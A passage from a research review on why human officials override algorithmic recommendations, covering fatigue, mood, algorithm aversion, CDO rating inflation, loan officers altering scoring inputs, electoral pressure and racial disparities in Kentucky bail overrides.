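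The lunch break made no visible difference to how often judges released defendants. Release rates in the half-hours before and after lunch differed by only 0.5 points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 3). Cases just before and just after lunch were very similar, so this comparison is more reliable than the one across a whole morning. If the release rate had fallen before lunch because judges needed food or rest, it should have recovered afterwards.

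Shroff and Vamvourellis also studied something closer to an override, by checking whether judges followed the prosecutor's request in the 39,157 hearings where it was known. Judges agreed to 99 percent of requests for release but only 57 percent of requests for money bail. If tired judges take the easy course of agreeing with a recommendation, agreement should rise during a session and fall after a meal. The study found no measurable change of either kind, although the estimates for the minutes closest to lunch are imprecise. A prosecutor's request is not a validated score, and prosecutors can get tired too. Judges also refused so many requests for bail that agreement may not have been their default.

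*Tired Judges?* (2022), a smaller study of 284 bail hearings before two judges in New Jersey, found that longer sessions and later cases affected the amount of bail both judges set and how much one of them engaged with the hearing. But according to Shroff and Vamvourellis, it found no evidence that fatigue changed how often the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

In the most rigorous test, Andersson and colleagues studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate each call from 0 (the patient can wait) to 4 (the patient needs care immediately). A journal accepted their plan before they could see the data, so they could not choose the analysis with the most striking result. They predicted that tired nurses would give the rating they personally used most often for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

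One comparison used the overlap between shifts. In the early afternoon, nurses from the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups answered calls from the same queue, so chance largely determined which nurse got which patient. The other comparison was between busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. The full dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but only between 2,779 and 9,648 calls met the conditions for each test.

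None of the four tests reported by Andersson and colleagues supported decision fatigue. In each test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect (a Bayes factor above 22).

Those figures overstate the case, because a Bayes factor also depends on which effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand. Under their statistical model, even a difference of ten points was quite possible, although the scale runs only from 0 to 4. With a range that broad, any small difference counts as support for no effect. A narrower range would have given much weaker support.

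Nurses near the end of a shift rated calls 0.07 points more urgent than nurses who had just started, a difference that would be just significant in a conventional one-sided test. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7 percent higher, with an interval from 6 percent lower to 20 percent higher. Before a break, both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. An earlier study in an orthopaedic clinic had found that the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40 to 20 percent over half a day, and Andersson and colleagues designed their study to detect an effect half as large. Their results rule out an effect of that size in these comparisons, but not a very small one.

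Other research on health workers seems more favourable to the theory. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, collected 82 publications and found significant effects in 45 percent of the quantitative tests. If fatigue had no effect and researchers reported every test, only about 5 percent should be significant. But the studies defined fatigue inconsistently and often measured it poorly, which makes it easier to find some pattern that fits. For example, researchers have counted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer cancer screenings and fewer operations late in the day all as signs of decision fatigue.

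Time of day can be a misleading measure of tiredness. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at about 8 a.m. and 21.1 percent at about midnight, but people who call at midnight have different problems from people who call in the morning, and their local clinic is closed. Reviews can also mislead. Choudhury and Saravanan's table lists "erroneous decisions" as an effect of fatigue in Shroff and Vamvourellis's study, which measured how often judges released people but not whether they were right to do so.

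The evidence on fatigue is therefore indirect and contested. Fatigue is unlikely to have a large effect across most kinds of professional decision. Smaller effects may exist in particular workplaces, and very long shifts or lack of sleep might matter more than a normal working day. The Swedish nurses had a computer system to guide their questions, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how they used it, so even this study could not test whether tired people overrule a system more often.

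### Workload and accepting advice

Being busy is different from being tired, because someone who has just started work may already have a long queue. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, tested the effect of a queue in a laboratory. The participants served customers, and Snyder and colleagues gave them the task of recommending jokes. Some participants had a good algorithm to advise them, some had a poor one and some had none. Customers arrived quickly for some participants and slowly for others. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

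Participants were more willing to follow the algorithm when it was good and also when customers arrived quickly, so a heavy workload led to fewer overrides. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the good one made better recommendations and those with the poor one made slightly worse ones. When the algorithm is poor, pressure to work fast encourages people to accept recommendations they should overrule, which is the error that automation bias produces.

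Following advice did not always save time. Only participants with both a heavy workload and the good algorithm worked faster than those without an algorithm, although everyone would have gained from working faster. Many people evidently thought about the advice for a while before taking it. The faster group became especially quick in the later rounds, when they accepted the algorithm's advice more and more often.

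That last change may have come from participants learning that the algorithm was good, rather than from fatigue. In an earlier version of the research, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), people relied more on the algorithm after receiving a general description of its benefits, which suggests that knowledge of the algorithm matters.

This is direct evidence, but it comes from one laboratory experiment in which the consequence of a bad decision was a bad joke. A judge who might release a dangerous person may respond to a long queue differently. The result mainly counts against the assumption that pressure makes people override more.

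Accepting a recommendation is convenient when it finishes the task. A federal probation officer who accepts one, for example, avoids having to justify an override in writing. But sometimes following the recommendation creates work that an override avoids. The Alibaba packers' larger boxes and the Zalando managers' uniform discounts may be examples. These cases are direct evidence on convenience, but only the pricing experiments measured the cost, and they did not separate convenience from the managers' other reasons.

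### False alarms and dismissing alerts

Hospital alerts are the clearest case of a recommendation that creates work. To act on a warning that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a nurse or doctor has to stop and examine the patient, but dismissing it may take one click. Clinicians who see many false warnings can come to dismiss new ones without reading them properly, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Despite the name, this is a habit learned from experience and need not involve tiredness.

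The habit is easy to learn because even a fairly accurate alert can be wrong most of the time when the danger is rare. Suppose a hypothetical ward system monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. If it detects 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980, then 98 of its 114 alerts are false.

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
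| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14 percent, are correct. A nurse who dismisses every alert will be right 86 percent of the time and will rarely see an immediate reason to stop, but will miss all 16 patients whom the system could have helped save.

As with other overrides, the rate alone is a poor measure of how well staff choose. Suppose two nurses each receive these 114 alerts and dismiss 95 of them. One looks at each patient's chart first and wrongly dismisses two real cases. The other dismisses alerts at random and wrongly dismisses about 13. Both nurses have the same override rate, and most of their overrides are correct. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to check whether each nurse dismisses false alerts at a higher rate than true ones.

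The action an alert recommends also matters. A 14 percent chance of sepsis is a poor reason to start powerful drugs but a very good reason to examine the patient. A clinician who rejects automatic treatment may be using good judgement, but one who doesn't examine the patient is probably acting out of habit.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* gives two simple models of how people stop responding. Let *J* be the chance that a person follows the system when it disagrees with them, and *b* their initial readiness to do so. The two models are:

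- limited capacity: *J* = *b* − *f*(share of past cases with a high-risk flag)
- low trust: *J* = *b* − *f*(share of past cases in which the system was wrong)

In both, *f* is a function that increases with the share in brackets. In the limited-capacity model, people respond less because they can act on only so many warnings, even if every warning is correct. In the low-trust model, they respond less because they have seen mistakes. A more accurate system would solve the trust problem but could leave staff with more warnings than they can handle.

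In both models, the response to one case also depends on the cases before it. After a morning of false alarms, a nurse may dismiss a patient's alert that would have prompted an examination the day before. The patient's condition and the system's evidence are the same, so the recent run of errors is an extraneous factor unless it shows that the system has stopped working properly.

These are assumptions about behaviour. The paper's simulations work out their consequences and make the mechanism clear, but they don't measure how often clinicians behave this way and can't show how much harm it does. The paper also cites Wong and colleagues (2021) for the point that a small number of bad sepsis predictions can cause alert fatigue. Dismissing an alert is an override, so alert fatigue concerns overrides directly, unlike the research on hungry judges.

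### Mood and unrelated events

The effect of emotion on decisions is hard to isolate because the facts that upset a decision-maker are often relevant to the case. A judge who is angry after hearing about a cruel assault may also have good legal reasons to be strict. Researchers therefore look for events that affect a judge's mood but have nothing to do with the defendant.

Football results are one such event. Meier and colleagues report that Eren and Mocan (2018) found judges ruled more harshly after their college football team had lost. Shroff and Vamvourellis describe the effect as following *unexpected* defeats. This matters for the study's design because an unexpected defeat is more likely to disappoint a judge than a predicted one, and its timing is unrelated to which defendants are in court that week. Meier and colleagues also cite research in which judges ruled more harshly after terrorist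 attacks and more leniently on a defendant's birthday.

These results are indirect evidence about overrides, and they are open to the same criticism as the research on fatigue. Many events could plausibly affect a judge's mood, and a researcher with a large set of court records can test dozens of them. If the researcher tests 20 events that have no effect, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5 percent level is about 64 percent. A study that names one event in advance and then tests it on new court records is far more convincing than another reported effect of this kind.

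The best direct evidence on emotion is the earlier finding that bail judges overrode more release recommendations after hearing an unrelated violent case. Fear or anger is a plausible cause, but the judges may instead have overestimated how common such crimes are, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

Mood should matter most in close cases. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* argues that irrelevant factors have more influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the relevant facts. It suggests checking whether a judge's ruling can be predicted before the hearing. If it can, the judge may be paying little attention to what people say in court. It applies this idea to about half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges.

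If this argument is right, mood mainly distorts the overrides with the weakest reasons. An officer who learns of a specific threat will probably raise the person's risk level in any mood. But when an officer has only the score and a slight sense of unease, a bad mood could decide whether they override it. Mood could therefore have a large effect on those cases and still have a small effect on the whole caseload.

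### Losing trust after a mistake

People also override a system because they have stopped trusting it. In the best-known research on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In a 2018 paper, they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results, even slightly.

The reaction is a poor guide because every forecasting system makes visible mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80 percent of cases and the person using it would be right in 70 percent. After only ten cases with known outcomes, there is an 89 percent chance that the person has seen the model make at least one error. Anyone who gives up on a system at its first error will soon give up on nearly all good systems. It would be more sensible to compare the model's error rate with one's own, but users seldom record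 what they would have decided without the model.

In some jobs people see only certain kinds of mistake. A bail judge may hear about a crime by someone the algorithm recommended for release, but never learns that a detention was unnecessary. A judge who learns from visible errors would come to think the algorithm is too lenient. This could encourage strict overrides, but it can't be the dominant influence everywhere, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode recommendations in both directions about equally often.

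By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. They trace the belief that people generally distrust algorithms partly to stories about how clinical psychologists reacted to Meehl's findings in the 1950s. These stories were repeated for decades and became accepted wisdom in the field.

Both results can be true, because the 2015 finding concerns people who have watched a system fail. Someone may readily accept a new tool, then lose faith in it after a few bad forecasts. Likewise, in the low-trust model, *J* starts at *b* and falls only as errors accumulate. Experience can also build trust, as Snyder and colleagues found when participants accepted the good algorithm's advice more often over time.

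There is therefore direct evidence of algorithm aversion, but researchers disagree about how common it is. An official's reaction may also depend on how much they know about the work. Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that experience helps people recognise inaccurate predictions but also makes them more reluctant to accept accurate ones, so they expect people with moderate experience to work best with an algorithm. If so, the officials with the most useful private information may also be the most likely to overrule a sound result.

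## Do financial interest and outside pressure distort overrides?

Financial interest distorts overrides, and the evidence for this is more direct than the evidence on tiredness or mood. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling complex securities paid the credit rating agencies' fees, and the agencies gave those securities better ratings than their own models supported. At a European bank, loan officers who earned a bonus for each loan changed applicants' data until the scoring system accepted them. Most of the evidence on career and public pressure is indirect, because it comes from judges and referees who had no automated decision to overrule.

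### How an interest differs from an error

A financial interest pushes decisions the same way each time, while the effects of mood partly cancel out, so a financial interest is easier to detect. If an official's mistakes are equally likely to be too lenient or too strict, about half of any 100 will be too lenient, and a split of 84 to 16 will almost never occur by chance.

However, overrides that go mostly in one direction don't prove that self-interest distorted them, because a well-informed official with nothing to gain will show the same pattern if the system is too strict. Researchers check whether overrides cluster where the official stands to gain, for instance where a small change earns a fee. They also check how the cases turn out, because cases overridden on the basis of real knowledge should turn out better than the system predicted.

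### Credit ratings that went beyond the model

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a fund that buys loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in layers, called tranches. The top tranche loses money only after losses have used up every tranche below it. Before the crisis, most CDO debt was rated AAA, the safest grade.

The rating agency's model simulates defaults among the fund's assets and finds a level of loss that the fund should almost never exceed. For a seven-year AAA rating, one agency, Fitch, allowed a 0.08 percent chance of exceeding it. The layers below the top tranche must be thick enough to absorb that loss, so:

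largest AAA share = 1 − extreme loss rate

If the extreme loss rate is 30 percent, the model supports an AAA rating for at most 70 percent of the CDO. A committee then decides the actual rating and may depart from the model. If it rates a larger share AAA than the model supports, that is a lenient override, which the finance literature calls a positive adjustment.

Griffin and Tang (2012) studied such adjustments to 916 CDOs at one leading agency in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* The figures below come from their 2009 working paper of the same title. The CDOs dated from January 1997 to December 2007. On average, the model supported an AAA rating for 63.4 percent of a CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5 percent. On a $1 billion CDO, this 12.1 percentage-point difference would turn $121 million of lower-rated debt into AAA debt.

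The agency adjusted in the lenient direction 84 percent of the time. The adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew each year to an average of 18.2 points in 2007. They were also largest where the model was least favourable:

| CDOs, by the AAA share the model supported | Model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

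Agencies had long said that they also considered factors outside the model, such as the fund manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency credit, which could have given them useful information that the model lacked. But after Griffin and Tang controlled for the model's result and for how far the CDO's assets exceeded its debts, these three factors explained less than an additional 1 percent of the total variation in adjustments. For 408 CDOs, they also checked a second simulation, of the cash each tranche would receive. CDOs that did better in that simulation did not get larger adjustments.

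By the end of July 2009, only 36.9 percent of the original AAA ratings were intact, and CDOs with larger adjustments had suffered more severe downgrades. Each extra ten points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by an estimated 21 to 38 percent, depending on which other factors the analysis includes. Risky assets do not seem to explain this, even though large adjustments mostly went to CDOs with weak model results. Under the model, those assets already needed a larger cushion against losses, and the adjustment removed part of it. If insurance or good management had made up for the missing part, the CDOs with large adjustments should have held up as well as the rest.

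The agency also departed from its own published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its default-probability limit for AA, a lower grade. New CDOs then began to meet the published AAA limit, but the agency kept applying the looser limit to older ones in later reports. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. Together, the two departures meant that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of what investors regard as safe debt.

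### Was money the reason?

A pattern of lenient adjustments doesn't show why the agencies made them, but they did have a financial motive, because the issuer of a security pays for its rating. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes the common concern that this arrangement distorts agencies' incentives when neither reputation nor the threat of penalties is enough to deter them. A bank putting together a CDO could pay a small fee to break its contract with one agency and try another.

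*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tests the motive by comparing Standard & Poor's (S&P), which it identifies as the agency in the earlier study, with its main rival, Moody's, on 716 CDOs that both had rated. The two agencies often disagreed about the assets, and their estimates of the chance of default differed by 30.3 percent on average. Yet they nearly always gave the same AAA ratings.

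The adjustments narrowed the gap between the two agencies. When Moody's model gave ten percent more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P gave seven percent more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's gave 3.5 percent more than its model did. Insurance or a skilled manager would be a reason to raise a rating regardless of the rival's view, but an agency afraid of losing the business has a reason to raise it specifically when the rival is more lenient.

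The later ratings count against the innocent explanation that each agency treated the other's view as useful evidence about the assets. Where S&P had at first judged the assets riskier than Moody's did, S&P later downgraded the CDO further, and the same was true in reverse. The stricter agency's original doubts, which it had set aside, evidently had some merit.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. That would fit a different explanation, in which agencies keep to their standards and issuers pick the most lenient one. Griffin and colleagues instead found worse results for AAA tranches that both agencies had rated, and they note that the earlier study's data stop before many of the downgrades. The two studies also cover different kinds of security, so both patterns may have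 existed.

### The agencies' defence

S&P denied that business influenced its ratings. In *Standard & Poor's Says Civil Lawsuit Threatened By DOJ Is Without Legal Merit* (2013), responding to a planned suit by the US Department of Justice, it argued that its analysts had acted in good faith on the same mortgage data as everyone else. It said that it had downgraded 400 mortgage securities in 2006, more than in any earlier year, and that another agency had given the same rating to every CDO the government challenged. S&P also said that its analysts took no part in fee negotiations and that their pay did not depend on the ratings they gave. Tillman (2007) had already testified to the Senate for S&P that some historical data had proved less reliable than before and that the housing collapse was worse than the company had expected.

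The collapse explains why so many ratings fell at once, but not why the ratings with the largest adjustments fell furthest. The argument that another agency gave the same rating is weak if the agencies were matching each other. The rules on analysts' pay are more relevant because they removed one personal motive, but the company still needed the business, and its managers could pass that pressure on to analysts.

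As part of a $1.375 billion settlement in 2015, S&P agreed to a statement of facts, published as the Justice Department's *Annex 1*. According to that statement, one goal that the head of S&P's global CDO group set for a new version of the rating model was a better market share. This manager and a colleague resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because they expected the changes to hurt business. In July 2005, S&P slowed the release of the new version after an investment bank warned that S&P would lose deals because of it. In early 2007, staff who monitored mortgage securities recommended public warnings on about 30 deals, but a committee that included people from the side of the business that rated new securities approved warnings on only 11.

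These facts show that commercial concerns reached people with power over the results. But they are about the model and the monitoring of old ratings, so they don't prove that money drove the committee's adjustment of any particular CDO. S&P settled without admitting wrongdoing, PBS reported, though the Justice Department stresses that S&P admitted business concerns affected decisions on its models.

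Moody's reached its own settlement of nearly $864 million in 2017. According to the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged that from 2004 it had rated some AAA CDO securities by a more lenient standard than its published one, without telling the general market. Moody's (2017) noted that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law.

Loosening the standard has the same effect as overriding many cases at once, but no single case looks like an exception. An outsider who compared each rating with the standard actually in use would have found nothing wrong.

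### Loan officers who changed the inputs

Some institutions try to solve the problem by forbidding overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that forbade them for consumer loans. A computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), based only on recorded facts such as income, debts and payment history. The system rejected any applicant rated worse than a cut-off, and the loan officer could not overrule it. But the officer entered the data, and could change it and ask for a new rating.

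Officers had good reason to try, because a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan accepted was worth about 20 times as much to the officer as improving an accepted loan's rating by one step. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least weekly.

One application shows how it worked. In May 2009 a customer asked for €4,000, with a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000. The system gave a rating of 12, one step too low. The officer then made these changes:

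1. Income rose to €1,950 and debts fell to €10,000. The rating improved to 11, which was enough.
2. Debts rose to €19,000. The rating fell below the cut-off again.
3. Debts returned to €10,000, and the officer booked the loan.

The last step is hard to explain as correcting a typing error, but a single case could be unusual. Berg and colleagues had data on 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's main records kept only the final attempt for each application, but a little-used risk management system had kept every attempt, generally without the officers' knowledge.

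The worst acceptable rating was 14 until the end of 2008 and 11 from January 2009, which made it possible to test whether the cut-off affected officers' behaviour. Applications whose first score just missed the cut-off got many more attempts than those that just met it, and the jump moved when the cut-off moved. The average rose from 2.09 attempts at a rating of 14 to 3.23 at 15 in the earlier period, and from 1.93 at 11 to 2.76 at 12 in the later one. If officers were only correcting mistakes, the number of attempts should have had little to do with the cut-off.

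More attempts could still mean more care, since an officer has little reason to look for errors in an application that has already passed. The default rates make this unlikely. The table compares loans that officers tried to score once or twice with loans that took more attempts, all with the same final rating:

| Period | Final rating | Defaults within a year, 1–2 attempts | Defaults within a year, more than 2 |
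|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 (just acceptable) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 2009–2010 | 11 (just acceptable) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

At better ratings, where nobody needed to alter anything to get the loan approved, defaults did not differ significantly. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession and when the officer had lowered the customer's recorded debts or costs. Lowering these is easier than inventing income, which must be documented. The customer's first rating predicted default, but the later improvement gave the bank no useful information.

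Berg and colleagues did not assign pay at random, so their study can't show exactly how much manipulation the bonus caused. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), adds that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year, when a missed target becomes urgent. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

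An officer who can't replace the system's prediction, *f*(*X*), can still make a hidden override by changing the inputs, *X*. The bank's ordinary records would have shown no overrides and a series of loans that the system had approved. But these determinations were no longer evidence-supported, because their inputs were false. A ban on overrides therefore controls less than it seems to when the same person supplies the data and benefits from the result.

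*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) isolates the effect of pay more cleanly. It analyses an experiment in which a bank moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The rate at which they made loans rose by 31 percent, the average loan grew by 15 percent and the default rate rose by 28 percent. The officers also gained more influence over which loans the bank approved. The study concerns lending judgement in general and does not count overrides, so it is only indirect evidence that financial interest distorts them.

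### When lenders' discretion helps

Loan officers can also have soft information, which is the usual name for things a form leaves out, such as whether a shop is busy or how its owner dealt with an earlier debt. Whether officers collect this information and report it honestly also depends on their incentives.

In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over lending. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that after this change, the internal risk rating at the bank they studied predicted loan outcomes better and was more closely linked to the interest rate. The rating also worked better when the officer had spent longer working with the branch president who approved the loan, perhaps because the two had learned to read each other's assessments.

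This is indirect evidence, because the officers helped to produce the rating instead of overruling one. The reform also came soon after China joined the World Trade Organization, and other changes in banking at the time could have played a part. Still, it is a useful contrast with the European bank, where an officer's responsibility for a loan ended as soon as the customer had the money. Discretion is more likely to bring in knowledge when the person who uses it has a reason to care about the outcome. (Local knowledge may come with a preference for borrowers of one's own group, which is a separate problem.)

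### Elections and home crowds

An official with no money at stake may still want to keep a job or avoid an angry crowd. Elections help researchers study such pressure because their dates don't depend on how serious a defendant's crime was.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges gave longer sentences as their next election approached. They attribute at least 1,818 years of additional prison time to this effect. They argue that voters know little about most of a judge's work but are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy.

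*Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman 2013) found a similar cycle in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10 percent longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the start. Much of the increase came from sentences above the state's guideline range, which judges imposed 50 percent more often by the end of the cycle. This is close to direct evidence on upward overrides, but the study can't show whether judges were overruling sound determinations, because a guideline range is a rule about punishment and not a validated prediction.

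Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Pressure to look tough therefore reduced overrides when the algorithm had already recommended detention. The direction of the pressure matters more than any general effect it has on the number of overrides.

Football referees provide a simple example of crowd pressure. At the end of a match, they decide how much time to add for interruptions. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) found that referees in Spain's top league added nearly twice as much time when the home team was behind by one goal as when it was ahead by one. This favours the home side, because extra minutes give a losing team a chance to equalise. Referees showed no such bias in matches that were not close, where a few minutes would hardly matter.

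The bias also changed when the league increased the reward for winning, and it varied with the size and make-up of the crowd. The referees seem to have responded to pressure from the crowd, without being bribed. This evidence is indirect, because no system had calculated the correct amount of time and most officials who override an automated score don't work in front of spectators. Still, it suggests that social pressure can bias trained professionals even when their job requires them to be neutral.

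### Fear of blame

Probation officers who override a risk score nearly always raise it, and fear of blame is an obvious explanation. A later crime can show that an officer was too lenient, but nothing shows that an officer was needlessly strict.

A short calculation shows how blame can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of risk. Let *p* be the chance that a person will offend if released, *R* the harm from releasing someone who offends and *D* the harm from detaining someone who would not have. Detention does less expected harm when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means when:

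*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

If a wrong release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the official should detain people whose risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the official also expects to be blamed personally for a wrong release, and minds that blame as much as five needless detentions, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 percent. The official will then detain everyone whose risk is between 10 and 20 percent, even though they should go free by the official's own view of the harms.

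An official who sincerely thinks a wrong release is nine times as bad as a needless detention will also use a threshold of 10 percent. The two officials make the same decisions, so researchers cannot use the share of upward overrides or the later arrest rates to tell fear of blame from honest caution.

Part of the imbalance may arise because just over half of the people with discretionary overrides in the 2020 federal study started at the lowest level, so they could only be moved up. But officers also moved almost nobody down from the highest level, where down was the only possible direction. Fear of blame could explain that, and so could a belief that the score understates danger more often than it overstates it.

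The election studies offer better evidence because the visibility of a mistake changes over the election cycle but the danger to the public doesn't. A merely cautious judge would be as strict just after an election as just before one, so the cycle in sentences is a sign of pressure. It would help to know whether the cycle disappears among judges who are about to retire.

A probation service could test this more directly by telling a random group of officers that the agency will take public responsibility whenever they keep to the score, while the other officers work as before. If the first group raises risk levels less often, fear of blame was part of the reason for raising them. If officers raise them only out of honest caution, the announcement should make no difference, because it changes the risk to the officer but not the risk from the person under supervision.

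It would be a weaker test to show officers how many of the people they moved to a higher risk level stayed out of trouble. If upward overrides then fell, it might be because officers had become embarrassed about being needlessly strict, but it might equally be because cautious officers had learned something about the real level of risk.

The direct evidence doesn't settle the question. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after hearing an unrelated violent case, which may have reminded them of how a release can go wrong. Yet over the whole period they overrode the algorithm in both directions about equally often, so fear of blame can't have dominated their decisions.

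### When the institution changes the tool

Pressure can also come from the institution that owns the system. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people it may deport, introduced a computer tool called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2012 and 2013. The tool used a person's criminal record, family ties and immigration history to rate how dangerous they were to the public and how likely they were to flee. It could recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor, and officers could override its recommendation.

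Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the tool in 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release. The change followed President Donald Trump's order for stricter enforcement. Officers could still release someone, but without the tool's support.

The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, which sued ICE in 2020, calculated from the agency's records that about 47 percent of people rated low risk at its New York office obtained release between 2013 and June 2017, compared with about 3 percent from then until September 2019. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit and cover a single office. It is also unclear how much of the fall the software caused, because officers were under the same political pressure as the people who altered it.

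Even before the change, more than half of the people with a low rating stayed in detention. Not all of those cases were discretionary overrides, since the law requires detention for some people whatever their risk. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security also concluded in 2015 that the tool was not effective in determining whom to release, so an officer who disagreed with it was not necessarily overruling a sound decision.

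The alteration also makes override rates misleading. If the original tool recommended release for 100 low-risk people and officers detained 53 of them, the override rate would be 53 percent. If the altered tool recommended detention for the same 100 people and officers released three, the rate would be 3 percent. Officers would appear far more willing to follow the tool, but only because it now recommends what the institution wanted them to do.

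A government may lawfully decide to detain more people, and could say so in a policy override that courts and voters can examine. Removing a possible answer from a risk assessment affects people similarly, but it makes a policy choice look like a finding about their risk.

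## Do overrides favour some people over others?

Personal ties and prejudice lead officials to favour some people over others in their overrides, while money and outside pressure tend to push overrides the same way for everyone. *Favouritism* is leniency towards someone with whom the official has a personal, social or group tie. *Prejudice* is harshness towards members of a group. Judges in Kentucky overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This was mostly because some judges overrode more often than others, and much less because individual judges treated the two groups differently.

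### How equal scores can lead to unequal results

Suppose a court has 400 defendants from group A and 400 from group B, all with the same low score and a recommendation of release. If judges override the recommendation for 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, they detain 40 people from group A and 80 from group B. People in group B are then twice as likely to go to jail, even though an audit of the score would find nothing wrong with it.

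The gap alone doesn't reveal its cause. Judges may be prejudiced against group B or may favour group A, and the records would look the same in both cases. They may also have private information that some people in group B are riskier than their scores imply. Or perhaps no judge distinguishes between the groups at all:

| | Strict judge, overrides 25% | Lenient judge, overrides 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
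| Group A | 25 of 100 | 15 of 300 | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Group B | 75 of 300 | 5 of 100 | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Each judge in the table treats the two groups identically. Group B does worse because most of its members live in the strict judge's district. To find out whether individual judges discriminate, researchers have to compare people who came before the same judge.

### Money bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail judges use a checklist score. Between 2011 and 2013, for example, a defendant got 7 points for already having a case pending and 2 points for having no verified local address. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. In June 2011 a new state law made release without money bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could still override the default upward by requiring money bail, but had to give a reason.

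Judges often didn't follow the recommendations. If they had followed every one, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent.

The new law helped white defendants more than Black ones. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured its effect in about 142,000 cases by comparing defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, for whom the law recommended nothing. The law's recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants who did so by 9.4 points. Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had avoided money bail about equally often before the law, but afterwards the white defendants were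 10 points more likely to avoid it.

The scores explain only part of the gap between the groups. Black defendants had higher scores on average, mainly because more of them had missed court dates or had earlier convictions for felonies or violence. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual difference was 9.3 points, so nearly two thirds of it came from judges' discretion.

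Private information doesn't convincingly explain this difference. Judges learned much the same things about defendants before and after the law, but before it they didn't treat the two groups differently at the same score. However, Albright's racial comparison covers bail decisions, not later arrests or missed court dates, so it can't show which overrides were mistakes.

### Differences between judges and within one judge's cases

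In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful over 30 percent are. Judges usually stay in one county, so the state resembles the invented court in the table.

When Albright accounted for each judge's overall response to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank from about 8 points to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendations less for defendants of all races. Among 114 judges with enough cases to compare, the average response to the law was about 15 points, but it was about 4 points lower for a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher.

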